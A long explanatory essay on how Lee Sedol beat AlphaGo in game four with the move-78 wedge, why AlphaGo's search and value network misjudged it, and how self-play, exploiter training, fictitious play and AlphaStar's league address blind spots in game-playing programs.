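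AlphaGo could not make this comparison because it had no estimate of how often a person would miss each reply. It might still have played B if its search had not yet found the quiet move. If that move had a low prior, the search would take longer to reach it, and B would look good until then. Once the search found the quiet move and visited it often, B's average would fall towards −1, and AlphaGo would tend to abandon B. AlphaGo was therefore most likely to set a trap when its search had not yet found the way out.

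AlphaGo also could only approximate perfect play. Silver and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search can converge on optimal play only as the number of simulations grows without limit.

AlphaGo's informal games against Fan, played at 30 seconds per move, prove that the October version was imperfect. Fan won one as Black and another as White, with the same komi. One colour must have a winning strategy from the start, so AlphaGo lost at least one game that a perfect player would have won.

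An imperfect player also doesn't know whether its position is lost. It has only a win rate, so setting a trap is risky. Suppose Black instead believes there is a 40% chance that A wins against every reply, and a 60% chance that A loses to the obvious capture as before. A then wins 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 43% of the time, while B still wins 60%. But B is the better choice only if White really does miss the quiet move more than 43% of the time. If White misses it 10% of the time, playing B instead of A would cut Black's chances from 43% to 10%.

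To gain from such a choice, AlphaGo would have needed information on how often Lee missed replies of this kind compared with other professionals.

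## How did Lee Sedol win the fourth game, and why not the fifth?

Lee lost the first three games, trying a different approach in each. In the first he played an unusual opening and then fought aggressively. Hassabis described the two sides as neck and neck throughout. In the second he played safely and headed for the endgame, where Yoo Changhyuk thought he made the mistakes that cost him the game. In the third he returned to his own style. Yoon (2016), in *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable*, reported that Lee attacked from the start to gain an early advantage, but AlphaGo defended successfully.

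At the end of the third game, Lee made the result depend on a ko, a fight over a point where each side can capture a single stone in turn. The rules forbid recapturing immediately, so a player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. AlphaGo won the ko and the game. Lee Hyunwook, a professional who commentated on the game, thought that some of Lee Sedol's last moves were meant to find out more about the program.

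Lee won the fourth game with amashi, a strategy of taking territory early and then invading or reducing the area the opponent has built up. Michael Redmond told the journalist Chris Garlock the next day that he thought Lee had been trying amashi since the second game (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master, is the model for the style, but Redmond noted that Lee kept taking profit and invaded only at the last minute.

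Amashi is usually a strategy for White, presumably because komi lets White win with slightly less territory. It is risky because if the invading stones die, the opponent's loose framework becomes solid territory. Much of the game then depends on one complicated fight, which may suit a player who is weaker than the opponent over a whole game but can still calculate better in a particular position.

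Lee was also under less pressure by then, since he had already lost the match. In 2024, he recalled feeling mentally exhausted after the third game but more at ease going into the fourth, according to Asia Business Daily.

### The wedge

AlphaGo played Black in the fourth game and held a strong position for the first half. By move 77 it had a large framework in the centre, and Lee needed to achieve something there. At move 78 he put a stone between two black ones, a move Go players call a wedge.

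The diagram shows the points around it. Letters mark columns, numbers mark rows, ● is a black stone, and ○ is a white stone.

| | J | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **13** | · | ○ | · | · | ● |
| **12** | · | · | · | ● | ● |
| **11** | · | ● | **78** | ● | ○ |
| **10** | · | **79** | **a** | · | ○ |
| **9** | ○ | · | ● | · | ○ |

Lee's stone at L11 had two liberties, L12 above it and L10 below. A black stone at L10, marked *a*, would have left it with one liberty and threatened to capture it. AlphaGo played K10 instead. White's group in the centre eventually broke out, according to apetresc (2016) in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19.

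AlphaGo gave move 78, a wedge, a probability of only 1 in 10,000. But the wedge is a standard tactic, and one contributor to the forum discussion thought AlphaGo should have seen it. Another replied that the black stone at M11 made it unusual in this position, and that Redmond had not anticipated it either.

During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but only realised this around move 87. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which had stood at about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore chose moves 81, 83 and 85 before its own estimate showed that anything was wrong.

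Yoon describes a black stone strangely placed on the right edge of the board at move 87, which commentators found hard to understand. Song Taegon thought the move gave up AlphaGo's territory and let Lee's expand. AlphaGo later played in the bottom left corner without reinforcing the centre. It then returned to sensible moves, but Lee kept his lead by playing safely, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

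Lee had little time to do this. He entered overtime 2 hours and 53 minutes into the game. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that he spent nearly two hours in his last overtime period, when he had 60 seconds for each move.

### Whether the wedge worked

Most of the detailed analysis suggests that move 78 should have failed, although the Chinese professional Gu Li called it divine and many accounts since have treated it as a winning move that a computer could not see. Redmond went through the variations after the game and told Garlock he was convinced the move didn't work. Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional commentating for the American Go Association, found nothing that worked for White if Black answered at L10. The professionals Zhang Dongyue and Cho Hyeyeon came to similar conclusions, according to contributors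 to apetresc's discussion.

An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who wrote for Go Game Guru, posted the line that he considered Black's strongest:

| Move | Player | Point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Black | L10 | Threatens to capture the wedge |
| 80 | White | J11 | Attacks the black stone at K11 from the other side |
| 81 | Black | J10 | Blocks below |
| 82 | White | G11 | Opens a second point of attack further left |
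| 83 | Black | F10 | Answers it |
| 84 | White | K12 | Threatens to capture K11 |
| 85 | Black | G10 | Protects against a cut at H14 |

The last move is critical. Black's stone at K11 has one liberty left and White will capture it next, but Black instead repairs a weakness several points away. An and Kim judge that White gains too little beyond that one stone.

The reply at L10 was hard to find during the game. An said he hadn't seen it while watching, and Gu Li and the Chinese champion Ke Jie did not examine it in the commentaries they streamed. Gu doesn't seem to have considered this reply, which refutes the wedge, so his praise is weak evidence that the wedge worked. Strong professionals might also have made AlphaGo's mistake. Not everyone found the position so difficult, and a 4-dan British amateur wrote that his first instinct had been to threaten the stone from above or below.

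White may have had better options after L10 than the ones An considered. One contributor relayed a variation in which White gives up the fight in the centre, reduces Black's top side by about 10 points and gains about 15 on the right. The analysts who proposed it thought the game would then have been difficult for White but close enough to continue. Some professionals apparently also thought the wedge would have worked if Lee had first played at G11.

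Later programs, much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, give independent evidence. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero for analysis*, a Go player tested Leela Zero, an open-source program trained through self-play. He first gave it the position after move 77 and let it run 5 million simulations. It put Black's win rate above 80% and never considered the wedge.

He then placed the wedge on the board and used Leela Zero to find Black's replies. They matched AlphaGo's until move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8 and Leela Zero chose L14. From there he had Leela Zero play both sides with 2 million simulations per move, and Black won.

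Leela Zero missed L10 too, so this experiment can't show how good that reply was. It does suggest that K10 need not have lost the game, and that AlphaGo's move 83 may have done more damage. But it was a single game, and the program playing White would never have chosen the wedge and may have followed it up less well than Lee did.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a brief review using the later program KataGo, points to the same conclusion. It reports that KataGo, playing Black, would keep a comfortable lead in the continuation.

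### Did the low prior starve the search?

A popular explanation for the loss is that AlphaGo hardly searched move 78 because it had given the move such a low prior probability. The selection formula shows roughly how little searching such a move receives.

If every move in a position has the same average value Q, the search chooses only by the exploration bonus, which is proportional to P / (1 + N). Over time the bonuses even out, and each move's share of the visits becomes about equal to its prior P. After 100,000 simulations from that position, the visits would be roughly as follows.

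| Prior | Share of visits | Visits out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 10 |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from AlphaGo's records of the game. But the published version of the search added a position to its tree only after about 40 visits, so ten would be too few to add the position after the wedge. AlphaGo would not have begun to compare K10 with L10 until Lee played the wedge.

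The low prior may therefore have left AlphaGo with less earlier search to use. It kept the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next, so after an expected move it already had many simulations to build on. Uberdude, a contributor to the Life in 19x19 discussion, suggested that after the wedge AlphaGo had to rely almost entirely on the search it did on that turn. Another contributor, yoyoma, replied with a chart of the players' time use showing that AlphaGo took about a minute over move 79, as over most moves. It spent longer on move 87, when its win rate fell. AlphaGo's time management apparently responded only to changes in its own evaluation, not to unexpected moves.

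AlphaGo's limited search of the wedge before Lee played it can't by itself explain the loss. If the wedge didn't work against correct replies, overlooking it did no harm up to that point, because a perfect player would also have let Lee play it. Once he did, the prior probability AlphaGo had given the move no longer mattered. AlphaGo was now searching its own replies and had a minute to compare them.

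An earlier game also shows that AlphaGo could find a move with a very low prior. Its 37th move in the second game was one of the most admired of the match, and Google also put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway, presumably because the first simulations of the move returned good results. How AlphaGo treated an improbable move therefore depended heavily on how it evaluated the resulting positions.

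### Why AlphaGo chose the wrong reply

After Lee played the wedge, AlphaGo could still fail either by overlooking the line of play that mattered or by reaching the right positions and misjudging them.

David Ormerod's suspicion was of the first kind. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on moves that do well on average, so it can misjudge a move that works only if the player follows it up precisely. An's line after L10 is an example, because Black has to find J10, F10 and then G10.

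In an example with invented numbers, the policy network gives the first two of these follow-ups a probability of 50% each and G10 10%. Early simulations roughly follow these probabilities, so if White plays as in An's line, Black plays correctly in only about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% of them. If the rest go badly for Black, L10 starts with a poor average. The search then turns to K10 and may never simulate L10 enough to show that it works.

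The same problem can make a bad move look good. If K10 loses only to an exact sequence by White, most simulations will miss that sequence and favour Black. An's verdict, quoted by Lyons, that after move 78 "Lee's play was perfect" fits this possibility.

Hassabis's figures are evidence for the other kind of failure. The 70% he reported came from the value network, which judges a position without looking ahead, and the number stayed high for several moves after the supposed mistake. If Black was already losing, the network was misjudging positions that had actually arisen on the board, which overlooking a hidden line would not be enough to explain. The Leela Zero experiment complicates this argument, because if Black was still ahead until move 83, the network was right at move 79 and wrong for only a few moves afterwards.

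AlphaGo also had several more chances to search. By move 85 it was searching from a position six moves further on, so a danger that had been eight moves away would now have been only two away. Its estimated win rate seems to have dropped suddenly rather than gradually as the danger approached, which suggests that search depth was not the whole problem and that the value network also had trouble with this kind of fight.

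DeepMind was undecided about the cause three months later. Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, discussed move 79 in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. According to *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover, Huang's slide listed two possible causes, both phrased as questions. One was a horizon effect, in which the decisive moves lie too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness of the value network due to too few similar positions in its training set. According to the slide, the latest version no longer had the problem.

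The two causes probably worked together. A search cannot follow every line to the end, so it relies on the value network at the edge of the tree. If the network overrates the positions that follow K10, the search keeps visiting K10 and spends less time on L10. A longer search would have helped only if it had reached positions that the network evaluated correctly. One participant in the Life in 19x19 discussion thought it very unlikely that more time on move 79 would have been enough.

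The search records from move 79 could help to separate the causes. If L10 had few visits, the search did not explore it enough. If it had many visits and a low average value, the fault was more likely in the evaluation.

### The strange moves after the win rate fell

After its win rate fell, AlphaGo played some moves that made its position worse. apetresc complained that AlphaGo "basically melted down" and threw away the latent possibilities it still had in the centre. Several of these moves could succeed only if Lee overlooked an obvious reply.

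A losing human player sometimes sets traps too, but usually tries to make the right answer hard to find, whereas AlphaGo's threats were easy to answer. The way its search calculates averages is a plausible explanation, which another invented example can illustrate.

Black is losing and has two moves to choose from. The first is a solid defensive move, after which Black's win rate is 15%. The second is a crude threat. If White gives the obvious reply, the exchange has cost Black a little and the win rate is 14%, but if White plays elsewhere it is 90%. The search spends most of its simulations on the obvious reply, but because it also has to explore, 3% of them go to other moves. The average for the threat is then

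0.97 × 14% + 0.03 × 90% = 16.3%

which is higher than the 15% for the defensive move. As the search continues, White's other replies receive a smaller share and the advantage of the threat shrinks, but AlphaGo may have to move before it disappears.

The 3% in this example is a by-product of the search, not an estimate of how often Lee would miss the reply. A 9-dan professional would almost never miss the reply to an obvious threat, even with less than a minute for each move. Rollouts could make the error larger, because their fast policy would sometimes have failed to play replies that any strong player sees.

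AlphaGo's design also did little to discourage throwing away points. Training and search counted only wins and losses, so losing by 20 points was no worse than losing by two. A human player who is slightly behind tries to stay close in case the opponent slips later. When every move probably loses, a program that counts only wins may give up several points for a tiny improvement in its estimated chance of winning.

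### How well Lee had read AlphaGo

The match only slightly supports the first weakness Lee named, that AlphaGo had more difficulty with Black than with White. AlphaGo lost one of its two games as Black and none of its three as White, which could easily be chance. Its own estimates also favoured White, so Lee's remark may reflect the 7.5-point komi more than any flaw in how it played Black. Yoon quotes his other observation, that AlphaGo showed "some kind of bug when it faced unexpected positions". This is more interesting, although Lee had seen only one clear example.

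Commentators on the Korean channel BadukTV remarked more than once that Lee was playing differently from how he would against a person, and Song thought he had learned to read the program. In a translation of his explanation posted by a contributor to apetresc's discussion, Lee did not claim to have predicted AlphaGo's mistake and chosen move 78 to provoke it. He said that the fight had been harder than he expected and that he had feared another loss. He had searched for other moves and found none, and the praise for move 78 puzzled him.

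On this account, Lee didn't need to predict AlphaGo's reply. If every simpler move loses, a player should choose the move that makes the opponent's task hardest, whoever the opponent is. Solomon, another contributor, first called the wedge a bluff but then withdrew the word, because it was probably Lee's best move anyway.

When he retired in 2019, Lee described it as a tricky move. He told the Yonhap news agency that it was "not a move that should be countered straightforwardly", and Inquirer Technology's *Go grandmaster says computers ‘cannot be defeated’* (2019) reports that he attributed the win to a bug in AlphaGo's response. According to the technology site Neowin, Lee said that the same kind of bug still occurred in Fine Art, a Chinese program that people could hardly beat even with a two-stone handicap, and that when Fine Art did lose, it lost "in a strange way". Kim, in *Lee Sedol*,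 quotes him as saying on television the following year that he had won because luck was on his side.

Lee was modest about his win, and he made the later remarks after programs had become far stronger, but these remarks are still hard to reconcile with the idea that he foresaw K10. His choice of strategy is better evidence that he had learned about AlphaGo during the match. If Redmond was right, Lee tried amashi in the second game and kept returning to it until it produced a fight that AlphaGo could not handle. He would have needed some idea of where the program might be weak, but he would not have needed to predict any particular move.

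### Why the plan failed in the fifth game

Lee asked to play Black in the last game because he thought a win with Black would be more valuable. This made his task harder, since AlphaGo received komi and played White, which Lee thought was its stronger colour. He also could not steer AlphaGo back into the position from the fourth game, because he had reached it as White.

Redmond predicted that Lee would use amashi again, though it is an unusual choice for Black. The opening fitted this prediction. Fan describes Lee taking territory in the corners and playing the first moves so quickly that he seemed to have prepared them and anticipated AlphaGo's answers. At move 16 AlphaGo played a turn that Fan didn't recognise from earlier games, and Lee stopped to think.

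A fight then began on the left. Lee tried to capture a group of white stones, and by move 57 many commentators had found a way for White to come out ahead. AlphaGo instead played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let its own group die. Redmond, who traced the trouble to move 48, said it looked similar to the mistake in the fourth game. Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* likewise describes a big early mistake from which AlphaGo had to recover.

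Fan found in AlphaGo's data that its win rate had barely changed, and concluded that the program had not been "confused the way it had been in game 4". The win rate alone does not prove this, since it had also stayed high after a mistake in the fourth game. But Fan could point to what White had gained. At move 60 AlphaGo played a move at the bottom that Black could have refuted earlier, but the refutation would now have let White revive the dead stones on the left. By move 68 White had sealed Black into the corner and built a strong wall facing the centre.

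AlphaGo had therefore lost the local fight but kept a good position across the whole board. Fan still thought that it had missed a chance to settle the game there, so its play was a mistake, though a much less serious one than in the fourth game. MIT Technology Review's *Go master salvages a victory showing ingenuity in the face of a formidable AI* quotes Go Game Guru as saying that AlphaGo managed risk more precisely than people seemed able to, and was willing to accept losses. That made it hard to beat by winning a single fight, unless the fight decided the game.

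The decisive moment for Lee was the retreat at move 79, already described. AlphaGo's analysis suggests that if he had extended into the centre instead, his group would not have been safe, but White probably couldn't have killed all of it, and the result would have remained uncertain. If Fan was right that Lee retreated because he felt ahead, AlphaGo's local mistake helped it indirectly, because it led Lee to think he could play cautiously.

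| After move | What had happened | AlphaGo's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | The opening was over | 56% |
| 68 | White had built its wall at the bottom | Above 70% |
| 80 | Lee had retreated, and White took the centre | 76% |
| 90 | Lee had tried to reduce the centre and failed | 84% |
| 106 | White had protected a corner | 86% |
| 144 | Lee had invaded and survived, but White was stronger around him | 92% |

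Lee did make the late invasion that amashi requires, at move 107. His stones lived and connected to safety, but White grew stronger on the outside while he rescued them. Breaking out in the centre had destroyed most of AlphaGo's potential territory in the fourth game, but in the fifth White had enough elsewhere to stay ahead. Lee entered overtime at move 150 and spent the endgame looking for another chance, but remained a few points behind.

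Lee resigned the fifth game after 280 moves. Janjevic (2016) reports in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* that Lee still thought people could challenge a program of AlphaGo's level.

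## Why can a system trained against itself miss what a person finds?

AlphaGo had played tens of millions of games against itself before Lee beat it. Self-play can still leave a weakness in place for three reasons. The training games may rarely reach the positions where the weakness matters, both copies of the program may misjudge those positions in the same way, or the program may keep beating its latest copy without improving in general.

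### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

A network learns only from the positions that come up in its training games. Suppose a trick in Go takes three moves in a row by the same player, and a program in training plays each of them 1% of the time when it has the chance. If every game offers one opportunity, the program completes the trick with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million games. In 30 million games, about as many as DeepMind generated for AlphaGo Fan's value network, the trick occurs about 30 times. That network also learned from only one position per game, so those 30 games would supply 30 positions, many of them from before the trick or long after it.

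Training can make the trick even rarer. In this example, the first move appears in 300,000 of the 30 million games, but the second follows in only 3,000 of them and the third in 30. If the first move is a mistake without the other two, it usually leads to worse results, so training lowers its probability. Once that probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, the program completes the trick only once in 100 million games.

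DeepMind met this problem with AlphaStar, a program for *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, its results get worse at first, because it can't yet use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile.

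Average test results won't reveal a gap like this. A value network's squared error can be at most 4, which happens when it predicts a certain win and the game is lost. An error of that size on one position in a million adds only 0.000004 to the mean squared error, which was 0.234 for AlphaGo Fan's network. This fits Silver's remark that internal testing alone could not easily find the holes in AlphaGo's knowledge.

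Search can find moves that training missed, but a tactic that was rare in training may have a low prior probability, which may lead the search to neglect it too. Plaat contrasts this selective search with older chess programs, which tried every move because a harmless-looking one can start a deep attack.

A human player who needs to break into a framework can start from that aim and look for moves that serve it, however unusual, rather than wait for a trick to turn up by chance. Once the player finds a trick that works, they can repeat it, so a position that arose once in a million training games may then arise in every match game.

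A plausible explanation for AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game is that its training games poorly covered positions like those it faced. This is one of the two causes on Huang's slide, and counting similar positions in the training games would test it directly.

### Errors that both copies share

A program can also misjudge a position that it has reached many times. Suppose White can win a certain position with one accurate move, but the program plays that move only 2% of the time, and Black wins all the other games. The average result for Black is

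0.98 × (+1) + 0.02 × (−1) = +0.96

so the value network learns that Black is almost certain to win. This is an accurate estimate of what happens when the program plays itself. Against a person who knows the winning move, Black loses every time.

Self-play would often correct an error this simple. Each time White found the move, White would win, and training would make the move more probable. The error lasts longer if the move wins only when followed by several others that the program also undervalues, because White then plays the right move, follows it up badly and loses.

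The error can also persist because White avoids the position. The copy playing White uses the same value network, which rates the position as favouring Black. Self-play therefore never produces the games that could expose the error.

A human professional has learned from different games and teachers than AlphaGo, and so is less likely than another copy of AlphaGo to overlook the same moves. People share errors too, as when Gu Li and Ke Jie both overlooked the reply at L10.

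### Training an attacker to find the faults

Calculating a program's exploitability exactly would require examining every line of play against it, which is impossible in Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimated it by training an attacker. They froze the program they were testing so that it became a fixed part of the attacker's environment, like the rules. The attacker could then use ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, to find a strategy that scored well against the frozen program.

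The attacker may miss the best strategy, so its score is only a lower limit on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked the method on Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to solve exactly. Against one trained program, the attacker won 93% of the exact maximum. A nearly perfect poker strategy that didn't try to exploit the same program won only 30% of that maximum, so results against strong opponents can greatly understate how exploitable a program is.

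The target in Go was a program the team had trained using the method of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system that learns from self-play without human games. The target's policy network, without search, won every game against the Go program Pachi at 100,000 simulations. The attacker still learned to beat the target, however many simulations the target ran, although learning took much longer when the target searched more.

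The attacker won by exploiting how the target ended the game. It waited until the board was almost full before passing. Both programs then passed, and the attacker won on the count, though the target had predicted until the end that it would win.

Timbers and colleagues traced the mistake through the target's search. The policy network gave passing a very low prior, so it entered the search tree only very late. The value network then rated the position after the pass as a certain win. In one case, further search cut the estimated chance of winning to 23%, but by then passing had so many visits that the program chose it anyway. Their best guess is that self-play had produced positions like this only at the very start of training, and that the network had since stopped rating them as lost.

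This example depends on how computers score Go. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the game to the target, but most Go software counts every stone left on the board. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a strong program trained by self-play can make confident errors, but little evidence that a person could beat such a program at ordinary Go.

In chess, the attacker beat a version of the team's program saved after 50,000 training steps, but no version saved after 100,000 steps or more. Yet the chess program was weak and lost to the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. The team thinks the attacker failed because it won no games at the start and so had nothing to learn from. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program has no serious faults.

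### Beating the latest copy without improving

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to a new version that always plays paper. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before, but none is better overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as an agent "chasing its tail".

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, put the problem in mathematical terms. Let φ(v, w) be program v's probability of beating program w, minus one half, so that 0 means an even match. A game is **transitive** if every program has a rating f and

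φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a **transitive** game, the program with the higher rating is the favourite in every pairing. A game is **cyclic** if every program's results average to zero over all opponents, so any advantage against some comes with a disadvantage against others. The team proved that every game of the kind they studied is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

In an invented example of how rating and style combine, versions 1, 2 and 3 of a program have ratings of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, so each is slightly better than the last. But their styles also form a cycle worth 0.20 in each pairing.

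| Pairing | Transitive part | Cyclic part | φ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.25 | 75% |
| 3 against 2 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.25 | 75% |
| 3 against 1 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 40% |

A developer who tests each version only against the previous one sees two large improvements, even though version 3 would lose most of its games to version 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a purely cyclic game, the disc game, in which each program is a point in a circular area and

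φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

where the subscripts mark the two coordinates of each point. The best reply to any point lies on the edge of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from it. Training against the latest version therefore moves the program round the edge, and it is back where it started after four steps.

The team compared four training methods on Colonel Blotto and a variant of Lotto, two games about dividing limited resources. Self-play did worst, and methods that trained against a mixture of earlier programs did better. The comparison counted only the final program from self-play but the whole collection from the other methods. When the team kept every program that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in Lotto but slightly outperformed two of the three other methods in Blotto, so part of its disadvantage came from discarding old versions. The team chose these games because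 they are highly cyclic, so the results don't show how much cycles matter in Go.

### How common cycles are in Go

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, where each beats the one before and the first beats the last. In the proof, each player uses its early moves on one half of the board to spell out an identity number. Each then reads the other's number, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and resigns if it is the other player. The half-board has 180 points, and the order in which a player fills them can carry about 1,000 bits.

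Nobody trying to win would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the strategies in these huge cycles are weak. They hypothesise that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much results depend on style. The top is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows towards the best, where the more skilful player usually wins regardless of style.

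"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested its prediction on nine games by sampling about 1,000 artificial players for each and comparing their results. The popular games had the predicted shape, but the only Go board tested was 3 by 3. Even on that board, the strongest players had several styles that countered one another. The experiment can't show how many such styles exist in professional-level play on the full board.

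If the hypothesis holds for full-size Go, cycles were probably a smaller problem for AlphaGo than for a program that starts from random play. AlphaGo began by imitating strong amateurs and used search, and Czarnecki and colleagues argue that both put a program at a higher level of skill, where there are fewer cycles. A cycle could explain the fourth game only if an earlier AlphaGo had handled that kind of fight better than the version Lee played, and there is no sign of this in DeepMind's published accounts.

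### What fictitious play guarantees

**Fictitious play** is an older method of learning a game, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played. Vinyals and colleagues cite a 1951 paper by George Brown for the result that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and in these games no opponent can exploit either strategy.

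Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each always chooses the best reply to the mix of moves the other has played so far. Both start with rock and, when two replies are equally good, switch to the new one. They then play paper twice, scissors three times, and rock, paper and scissors three times each. After 15 rounds, each has played rock four times, paper five times and scissors six times. They never stop switching, but the three counts stay within two of each other, so each move's share approaches one third, which is the equilibrium.

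The guarantee applies to the average of a player's past strategies, so a player has to use the whole mixture to benefit from it. The opponent can still beat whichever single move the player has just chosen.

Large neural systems meet the conditions only roughly. Many compete using the latest network instead of a mixture of all past ones. They also can't calculate exact best responses. Fictitious play still works with some approximation, but *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that the reinforcement learning these systems use needs a lot of data and may fail to find a good response in complex tasks.

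Go meets the guarantee's condition that the game be two-player and zero-sum. But the guarantee also assumes that some step of the training can find the best response, including any trick that would beat the current program. If the learner explores at random and the trick turns up once in a million games, that assumption fails, however carefully the system averages over past opponents.

### Widening the set of opponents

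AlphaGo trained against a pool of its earlier versions. Such a pool helps with cycles but does less about shared errors, because versions with a common origin tend to have the same ones.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method, **policy-space response oracles**. A policy is a complete way of playing, such as a trained network, and an oracle is whatever procedure finds a good response to the opponents. The method starts with one random policy for each player and repeats four steps:

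1. Play all the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

Several older methods turn out to be special cases that differ only in the second step.

| Method | Opponents for the new policy |
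|---|---|
| Iterated best response | Only the most recently completed policy |
| Fictitious play | All earlier policies, equally often |
| Double oracle | The equilibrium mixture of the earlier policies |

Lanctot and colleagues note that even a policy trained against the equilibrium mixture may play poorly in situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore gave every policy in the collection a minimum chance of being chosen as an opponent, even if it seemed weak.

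The team tested how closely programs adapt to their training partners by training pairs of agents in laser tag, a simple game in which agents score by hitting each other with a beam. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random starting conditions, and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, these new pairs had a combined score 34% lower than agents that had trained together, and on the largest map it was 72% lower. A version of the new method reduced the losses to 5.5% and 15%.

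Agents with identical training can thus depend heavily on the habits of one partner. But we can't assume the effect would be the same size in Go as in laser tag, because laser tag involves hidden information and a combined score doesn't show who would win. Changing partners also made almost no difference in two other games, where the agents had little need to coordinate.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's developers had tried fictitious self-play, the neural version of fictitious play, and found it insufficient for *StarCraft II*. DeepMind compares their solution to practising with friends who try to expose a player's flaws instead of trying to become the best players themselves. The resulting **league** contained three kinds of agent:

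- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against old versions they could no longer beat and exploiters that had attacked them before.
- **Main exploiters** look for faults in the main agents. They don't have to play well against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that no member of the league can beat.

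When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league. Main exploiters then restarted from a network that imitated human players, and league exploiters sometimes did too. This encouraged new strategies. The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

In a collection that large, a program can easily neglect one dangerous opponent. If it beats 899 players every time and always loses to the last, its average win rate is still 99.9%. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose opponents from the league with a probability proportional to

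(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the main agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01. The agent therefore meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. It never meets opponents that it always beats. The team called this prioritised fictitious self-play.

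They compared the training methods in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. They used an Elo rating to measure average strength. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Training method | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
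| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that tended to lose to at least one earlier version of itself. Fictitious self-play avoided this but learned much more slowly, since it spent many games on opponents it already beat. Combining self-play with prioritised fictitious self-play gave the highest rating and the best results against earlier versions, though the rating was only 21 points above plain self-play.

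Adding exploiters helped much more. Main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. An agent with that rating should win about 85% of its games against the agent trained by plain self-play. Some of this gain may come from additional computing, because each exploiter also has to train.

Exploiters address shared errors directly because they are trained only to beat another agent, which may not detect its own mistake. They help less with coverage of possible strategies, because an exploiter must find a winning strategy before the main agent can learn from it. The team relied on human games for that coverage. Every agent began by imitating people, and training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Without any human data, the agent's rating was 149, below that of the easiest opponent built into the game.

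AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well it would resist an opponent who played it repeatedly to find weaknesses, as Lee did with AlphaGo. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### Work since AlphaStar

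The later paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal instead of leaving it to find any winning strategy. Its exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole. Goals help exploiters cover more strategies by directing them towards ones they would seldom try by chance.

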